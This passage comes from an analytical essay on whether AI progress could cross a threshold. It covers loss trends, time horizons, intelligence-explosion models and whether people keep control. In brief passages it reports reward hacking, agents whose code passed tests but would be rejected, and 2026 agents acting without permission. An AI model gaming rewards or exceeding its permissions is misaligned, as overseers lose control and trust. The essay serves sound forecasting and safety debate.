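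Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress after GPT-4. That change wouldn't explain the sharp fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

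Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to Pachocki's proposal to use it as a basis for limits on AI development. His main objection is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

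| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also worries that companies could game the measure. Another of his worries is that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score.

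Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't reflect gains from reasoning. He also pointed out that some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible value were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error. If it were zero, the fall would have removed only about a sixth.

These limitations make the rapid fall in loss more striking. From 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, which the loss curve doesn't show. In 2026 the underlying models started improving quickly as well. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

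### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods can produce the same result with less computation. Researchers call this saving algorithmic efficiency, and it is the measure most directly relevant to whether AI research advances in small steps.

The NanoGPT speedrun seems to show that it does. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 documented improvements. Together they made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4 percent each.

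An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the others contributed less than another tenfold gain. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

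Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it hardly shows up in small experiments. Suppose two methods are equally efficient at some small scale, but the new one's relative efficiency quadruples with every thousandfold increase in its compute. After two such increases the new method is 16 times more efficient, and after three it is 64 times more efficient, without any further invention.

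The speedrun is evidence that small improvements add up, but a few big ideas seem to have mattered far more than everything else over the decade that produced modern AI. The gains still arrived gradually, because researchers invented the transformer in 2017, when training runs were small, and its advantage grew with their size.

The gains from a similar idea might not arrive gradually today. If a company found a method that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, it could use the method immediately in a very large training run and get most of the benefit at once. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. But progress since 2017 has been smooth partly because computers were less powerful at the start, and that limit won't apply to the next big idea.

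### A bend, a jump or an exponential seen late

The measures could reflect a single exponential trend that most people noticed late, an increase in the growth rate, or a jump to a higher level followed by growth at the old rate.

Some of the surprise surely comes from people noticing progress late, as with the bacteria in the dish. A tool that can do a day's work feels very different from one that can do half an hour's. In January the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models, but seemed to have crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which much harder coding problems became possible. But late noticing can't explain a change in the doubling time.

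The best evidence that the trend has steepened comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research is the main cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these findings properly.

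In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in spring 2026, rather than a steeper trend. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they stay on the steeper trend. Marcus doubted in May that there had been even a single jump, because Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index.

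The loss of OpenAI's models comes closest to showing a jump. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, loss fell from about 0.99 to about 0.90, or roughly 0.03 a year. At that rate, the further fall to 0.76 would have taken almost five years, but it took less than one. By AI Impacts' method, the jump is therefore roughly four years, too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity. If you start from GPT-4 instead, the earlier trend is nearly flat and the jump comes to several decades, but that result depends on a difference of about 0.01 in loss, which a change in the tokens could easily produce.

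The evidence best fits a trend that has steepened, probably twice, first around 2024 as companies began to use reasoning models and again around the end of 2025. Critics can fairly say that neither change was a sudden crossing of a threshold. However, the argument from history assumes that the future will resemble the past, and forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they extend the earlier trend or the more recent one.

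### Paid work

All of these measures rely on tests, and AI tends to do better on tests than at work. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which AI agents wrote code that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Judgement is a weakness too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful.

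The Remote Labor Index is a good check because it uses real projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

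The index's rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has only learned to pass tests. But the index is pass-or-fail, so some of the rise probably comes from agents that were already close to an acceptable result. The best agent still fails more than half of the projects. Freelance projects also have a brief and an end, which a lot of salaried work lacks.

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show slower progress. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of agents working alone in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. This crude estimate suggests that AI's horizon on messy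 research work is much shorter than METR's 27 hours and is growing somewhat more slowly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a similar conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, particularly if the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time. He seems to be right that the well-known charts exaggerate what AI can do unsupervised. But a doubling time of five months is still shorter than the seven months that alarmed people in 2025.

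### How the forecasts have done

In 2023 Narayanan said that making models bigger had nearly stopped improving them. For a while this seemed right. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described in December 2024 the leading companies' reported disappointment with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4. But models kept improving through reinforcement learning, and then pretraining began to produce gains again.

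Some people expected the recovery. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* blamed the pause on a shortage of chips and on cheaper ways to improve models, and reported that researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the old trend. The fall in loss suggests the pause was temporary, as they expected, though loss can fall because of better methods as well as bigger models.

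Critics were more accurate about messy work. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (May 2025), Marcus rejected a forecast that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take people over an hour. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 23 percent of research tasks of two to four hours, so the forecast was probably too optimistic.

People who take the danger seriously have also been wrong, and recently they have mostly underestimated progress. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the horizon's growth, by then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of easy gains from reinforcement learning. Growth hadn't slowed by November. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of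 only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply on 10 November 2026. All its forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

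Naam thinks the original scenario had already overestimated how long a task AI can complete in real research, while Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. Both could be right, since Naam is looking at work that agents finish alone and METR was looking at how fast the models improve. The new forecast depends on model improvement continuing to lengthen the tasks that agents can finish alone. If that length doubles every five months, a two-hour horizon on OpenAI's research tasks would reach only about fourteen hours by the end of 2027.

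## Why a threshold might lie ahead even if none lies behind

Extending a trend, whether the older one or the steeper one, only works if the causes of progress stay roughly the same. The critics' third premise, that the future will resemble the record, assumes they will. People who reject it usually give one of two reasons. The first is that human intelligence seems to have passed a threshold even though brains grew gradually, so machine intelligence might too. The second is that if AI takes over the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next, which could hardly happen while people did nearly all the work.

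### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two are otherwise very similar. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra part for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed. Despite these similarities, humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts.

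Our ancestors' brains also grew a little at a time. Anyone measuring their skulls would have seen a steady trend and had no reason to expect cities. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more of much the same brain material was enough to open an enormous gap in ability, a threshold effect like the one in the nuclear pile. They think that if this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

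They don't claim to know what made the difference. It may have been language, abstract thought, or several abilities that achieved little until all of them were good enough. They also accept that AI may not face the same thresholds, since language models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. But AI might lack something that humans never lacked, such as good long-term memory, and improve abruptly once a company adds it.

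The growth of language models makes the comparison of sizes less alarming. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, about 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier. That is more than five successive increases by a factor of three and a half. The models became far more useful, but no single step looked like the change from chimpanzee to human. This suggests that size alone isn't enough, though it doesn't refute the analogy, because parameters aren't brain tissue. If so, the argument depends on a missing ingredient that nobody has identified.

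Paul Christiano replied to the analogy in his 2018 essay on fast takeoff. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so a simple change that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI developers are trying to make their systems good at such things. His general argument against jumps, that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first, therefore applies to AI but not to evolution.

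This is a good reply for any ability that developers can measure and train directly, but it's less convincing for abilities that arise as by-products of training. For example, training a model to predict text or get checkable answers right doesn't directly select for good judgement about research, so that ability could still improve in the haphazard way that human engineering did.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, took a position between the two in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He saw a strong argument that progress would eventually become much faster, because AI can use its own discoveries to improve itself and human brains can't. He was much less certain about when, and thought this self-improvement might not matter much until AI was already superintelligent. He also suggested that culture may have been an easy gain that evolution had left unused, which would explain why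 human progress was so rapid. Competing companies are less likely to leave such a gain unused.

### Tools and culture

Narayanan and Kapoor think the analogy gets the source of human power wrong. In a passage Lee quotes in Understanding AI, they say that people are powerful mainly because of their technology, and that prehistoric humans could shape their environment only slightly better than animals could. Lee adds that technology depended on large societies, which could support specialists such as miners and metalworkers. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old but has farmed for only about 12,000 years, so for about 96 percent of its history, people with modern brains had nothing like modern power.

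But chimpanzees have had just as long and haven't accumulated anything comparable, so the brain must have mattered too. Accumulation could also have a threshold of its own. If each generation forgets 3 percent of what its parents knew and discovers another 2 percent, knowledge dies out like the neutrons in a pile just below its threshold. If each generation discovers 4 percent, knowledge grows, and after a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, the difference is enormous. A slight improvement in memory or teaching could have taken our ancestors across that threshold without anyone alive at the time noticing. On this account both sides are partly right, because culture produced most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, but a small change in the brain allowed culture to start accumulating.

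A language model learns from the written record of human culture, so it doesn't need thousands of years to build up its own. Having already acquired that culture, it can't get a second enormous boost from it. Human evolution shows that a smooth change in brains can lead to an abrupt change in results. But it is a single case whose cause is still disputed, so it gives little idea of how likely such a change is in AI, or when it might come.

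### A feedback loop in two equations

The argument about AI research is easier to test. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company. They assume that the company gets no new chips, so that progress can come only from better software. The core of their model fits in two equations. Let $S$ be the level of software, measured by how much useful thinking the company gets from its computers, and let $R$ be all the research that anyone has done so far. Then

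$$S = R^{\,r} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto S.$$

The number $r$ is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the second equation, research speeds up as software improves, because the software is now doing the research.

For software to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But the AI is also working twice as fast by then, so each doubling takes

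$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the model gives these results:

| $r$ | Months for each doubling | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … | Every later doubling fits within about 41 months of the start |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 … | Progress keeps slowing down |

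The threshold is at $r = 1$, where $r$ is the closest thing AI has to a reactor's multiplication factor. Progress just above and just below the threshold looks similar at first. The second doubling takes about eleven months if $r$ is 1.1 and thirteen if $r$ is 0.9. By the fifth doubling, the figures are nine months and sixteen, and the gap keeps widening. Eth and Davidson stress that no single improvement has to be unusually large, as long as ordinary improvements lead to more research.

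Nothing can keep doubling forever, so $r$ must eventually fall. Eth and Davidson expect it to reach zero at the physical limits of the hardware, but they don't think those limits are just above human ability. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations while growing up. In early 2025, the largest AI training runs used nearly a hundred times that, which suggests AI could learn much more efficiently than it does.

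Software can also improve faster below the threshold than above it, at least at first. Suppose AI takes over the research and the first doubling takes a month. If $r$ is 0.7, the process fizzles, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If instead the first doubling takes a year and $r$ is 1.1, the "explosion" takes about sixteen years, so an outside observer might find the fizzle more frightening.

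The model also shows why the record is weak evidence about whether a threshold lies ahead. The second equation starts to hold only when AI does most of the research. Until then, the amount of research depends mainly on how many people companies hire, and progress can look equally smooth whether $r$ is 0.5 or 2.

### Good ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth like this would last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because it comes from running out of easy discoveries.

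Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. A famous 1960 model, based on a hyperbolic curve fitted to world population, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. United Nations projections now show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

These are good reasons to distrust the upper end of the curve. But the model already includes diminishing returns, since each doubling of software takes more research than the last whatever $r$ is. The speed at which returns diminish is what matters, and one of Thorstad's own examples counts against his argument. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. To keep up the pace, the industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort. Effort therefore doubled a little over four times while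 transistor counts doubled about 21 times, or roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. So $r$ was still about 5, even though ideas had become much harder to find. Eth and Davidson get similar figures for computing hardware, between 5 and 7, though they think these may be too high because factories also became cheaper to run for other reasons.

AI software is a different pond, of course. To estimate $r$ for software, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates, all from work by Epoch AI:

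| Field | $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant case, but its estimates of $r$ range from 0.8 to 2.4, so even it could fall on either side of the threshold. Their best guess is higher, between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as training a model further after pretraining and giving it abilities that earlier models lacked. Each might double $r$, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

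Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for language models and acknowledge that the data are poor. They measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing, but ideas also come from other fields. For example, the transformer uses a design feature that came largely from work on images. Counting more of this outside research might raise the estimate, because universities have probably expanded their research more slowly than AI companies. They also point out that the usual model treats better AI as if it were more AI, even though an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would be no help.

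### Better researchers or more of them

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to fix that last problem. In the usual model, enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

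An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how quickly people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a version of $r$ for each kind of progress, and the outcome depends on the lower of the two.

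For efficiency, the figure is about as close to the threshold as it could be. On the baseline estimates, AI gets roughly 2.5 times more efficient per year, while the research staff at a leading company grows about 2.4 times. In logarithms,

$$r = \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 2.4} \approx \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07,$$

with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability the figure is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs, and both figures came out above 1 in 49 percent of them.

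The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and Tadepalli says explicitly that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Published estimates of one input, efficiency growth, differ by a factor of about ten. Knowing its exact value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs would. AI companies are in the best position to measure it.

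A figure of 1.07 would also mean a fairly slow explosion. In the two-equation model, all the doublings together would take about 23 times as long as the first. They would take about 23 years if the first takes a year, but under two years if it takes a month.

### Running out of computers

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

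Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. AI companies seem to spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and one third on people. If that reflects how much each contributes, research output is roughly proportional to $K^{2/3}L^{1/3}$, where $K$ is computing power and $L$ is the number of researchers, human or automated. Doubling the researchers without adding computing power then raises output by only 26 percent. The effective value of $r$ falls by two thirds, which brings all their central estimates below 1. For language models, the estimate that Tadepalli quotes from their work falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

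That formula assumes a middling answer to the question of how easily extra thinking can replace missing computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this question with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Economists express the ease of replacement as an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can largely make up for a shortage of chips with more or better researchers. If it is below 1, the company can't, and the shortage eventually stops progress from accelerating.

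Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations of wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With their first model, they estimated the elasticity at 2.58, so an explosion looked possible. In their second model, they assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to about zero, so an explosion looked very unlikely.

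Both models used the same data. Their results differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper over the decade, while the largest AI models grew so fast that a full-sized experiment became more expensive. The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Better records would help, but the main disagreement is about whether important ideas need testing at full size.

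Eth and Davidson think AI experiments often don't need to be run at full scale. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and automated researchers could catch mistakes before running an experiment.

This is plausible for the many small improvements that companies make, but less so for the big ones. An automated laboratory that tested only small models might have discarded the transformer, because its advantage hardly shows at that size, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The laboratory could test several sizes and extrapolate, as people do now, but that would take more of the computing power that is supposed to be scarce.

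### How much AI already contributes

The second equation in the model is no longer purely hypothetical, because AI now does part of the research. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

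Some results don't rely on people's impressions. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another experiment, AI agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a strong one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. However, their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

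Judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad choice, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. That test isn't very demanding, because the human had gone wrong every time. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

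Outside estimates are lower than the survey's. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project published Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was roughly doubling coding speed, and cited Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was multiplying the work of AI researchers by 1.7. A METR study had found gains of only 4 to 20 percent, but METR thought its figures were too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part.

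These figures are for labour, and their effect on overall progress depends on how much computing power limits research, which is disputed. If labour counts for a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, then multiplying it by 1.7 speeds up progress by only 19 percent, and multiplying it by four speeds it up by 59 percent. To double the pace, AI would have to multiply labour by eight. Yet METR concluded in October that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast, mainly because of AI. Either computing power limits research less than the formula implies, or AI was contributing much more by the autumn, or METR credited AI with progress that came from extra chips. Outsiders can't tell from the redacted report which explanation is right.

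Forecasts are very sensitive to this one number. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's December update, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Eleven months later the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one company's research. A change that large in under a year is a reason to treat the present forecast as a serious warning, but not to rely on its dates.

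### Research that nobody can score

Most of Anthropic's best results come from tasks with a score, where an agent can try something, see whether the score improves and try again. A lot of research doesn't work this way, because the researcher first has to decide what would count as an answer.

Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). They found two good AI papers that weren't public yet and gave the main research question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as if for a major conference.

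They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and some of their first ideas were much like those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never really changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats, even though the human reviewers often made the same criticisms later. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these mistakes on one of the questions.

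Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own way of answering the question. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate and could be biased by it. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them and published most of the materials. Still, the failures they describe are too basic to be explained by the reviewers' taste. An agent left half its budget unused on a paper that had failed the agent's own review, which a competent researcher would not do.

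The bigger problem is that companies have released several stronger models since August, and Kirgis and colleagues hadn't yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5. An earlier attempt had gone only slightly better. In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported in January that three of their four attempts to have AI produce a machine learning paper by itself had failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted, but by an experimental conference that required an AI as first author. The mathematical results of the autumn were far more impressive, but a computer can check a proof. METR was disappointed in November with the evaluations that models designed, which suggests that the weakness in judgement hadn't gone away.

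Nobody knows whether that weakness is enough to prevent an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that working on checkable tasks can make AI faster and cheaper but won't lead to explosive progress. Anthropic answers that big new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. Both views fit the evidence so far. Computers can check efficiency, which is the more likely bottleneck in Tadepalli's calculation. So AI might be getting good at the half of the problem that matters most, while people are still needed for the other half.

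Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to Amdahl's law, the general rule behind Narayanan's point that instant coding would make software engineering only 1.5 times faster. If a fraction $f$ of the work goes $s$ times faster, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times faster. They say that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that AI can do might produce only a small one overall. This is true if AI can do half of the work, because the total is then about 2. But if AI can do nine tenths of it, the total is about 9. Thorstad uses the same figure of nine tenths to show that the speed-up can never exceed ten. That is a serious objection to someone who expects runaway growth. It's much less comforting if you are worried about a decade of progress arriving in a little over a year.

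Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, since its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company could remove the limit by letting Claude review the code too, and has begun to. Unlike a chip shortage, some bottlenecks last only as long as people insist on doing a step themselves.

### Waiting for experiments

Physical experiments are a harder limit to overcome, because a chemical reaction takes the same time however clever the chemist is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), a November paper by a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, uses this point to argue against the idea that a superintelligence could invent world-changing technology within days.

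Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one idea at a time. An agent's intelligence is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. If good ideas are rare, an agent that picks the best one 90 percent of the time can be at most nine times faster than one that does so 10 percent of the time. In the simulations, it was 1.8 to 8.9 times faster. The time each test took mattered even more. An agent that always picked the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred.

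The ninefold limit follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, so it isn't much evidence about real scientists. If human researchers picked the best idea only once in a thousand tries, the limit would be about 900. In the simulation, an intelligent agent also can't invent a quicker test, which is a large part of what good experimenters do. The simulation uses no data from actual laboratories either. But the point about waiting is sound, because a researcher who is right the first time avoids the failed experiments but still has to run the successful one.

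Luuk accepts that this protection is weaker when the work is purely digital, as most AI research is. Thorstad's argument from physical constraints has a similar gap. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, and AI can't speed all of these up thousands of times overnight, but Eth and Davidson's scenario needs no new chips. Physical limits therefore slow what AI can build more than they slow improvements in its software. If $r$ turns out to be above 1, software could improve enormously while drug trials and chip factories still run at close to their present speed. The danger would then depend largely on what such an AI could do with the machines, networks and people already within its reach.

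## Whether gradual progress keeps people in control

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of a very capable AI by arguing that people decide what it can access. A system might be brilliant at solving problems and still have no way to act on the world, and they expect people to grant that ability slowly. If they're right, gradual progress leaves plenty of time to adapt, as the argument's fourth premise says, and even quite fast progress might. The best test of this so far came in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had allowed them to do.

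### Capability and power

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" partly by its skills, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, and partly by its freedom to use the internet, order materials and direct experiments. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor count the skills as capability but the freedom as power. An AI that is good at theorems still needs somebody to open an account for it with a chemical supplier.

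They expect companies to be careful about this, because a business that deploys an AI it can't oversee risks expensive failures, and regulators can add to the pressure. They also expect something like a probation period, in which an AI that misreads its instructions would fail at unimportant jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

Their other reason for confidence is that adoption is slow. Factories used to have one steam engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners tried putting electric generators where the steam boilers had been, and gained very little. The real gains took about 40 years, because owners first had to redesign their factories around the assembly line, with power wherever a machine needed it, and change how they hired and trained workers.

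*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes similar caution with software. It cites an earlier review of about 50 kinds of program that predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still used statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to catch in testing. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the tests relied partly on the doctors' own judgment.

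In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Productivity data from 2026 still fit this picture of limited use fairly well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), put yearly growth in output per hour at the low end of its range over the past two years. At 2.1 percent a year, output per hour takes 33 years to double, while METR's time horizon doubles in under four months. The ratio between these doubling times means little because the two measures are so different, but AI can clearly become far more capable without the economy changing much.

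### The "profoundly abnormal" reply

Scott Alexander and others wrote the most detailed reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They agree that progress will be continuous, and say their forecasts show growth becoming very fast without any jumps. So neither side relies on the threshold premise. The two sides disagree about how much time people will have and whether people could control an AI much more capable than themselves.

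In their reply, Alexander and his co-authors argue that Narayanan and Kapoor judge adoption by the most careful users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Two days before work on the reply began, the social network X had released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". X took Grok down briefly and then put it back, and people kept asking it questions. Doctors can also start using a chatbot right away, even though hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool. The reply cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the share of lawyers using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

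More importantly for control, the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company doesn't have to rebuild a factory to use its own new model. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay, which is a large omission if military competition is what pushes governments to take risks.

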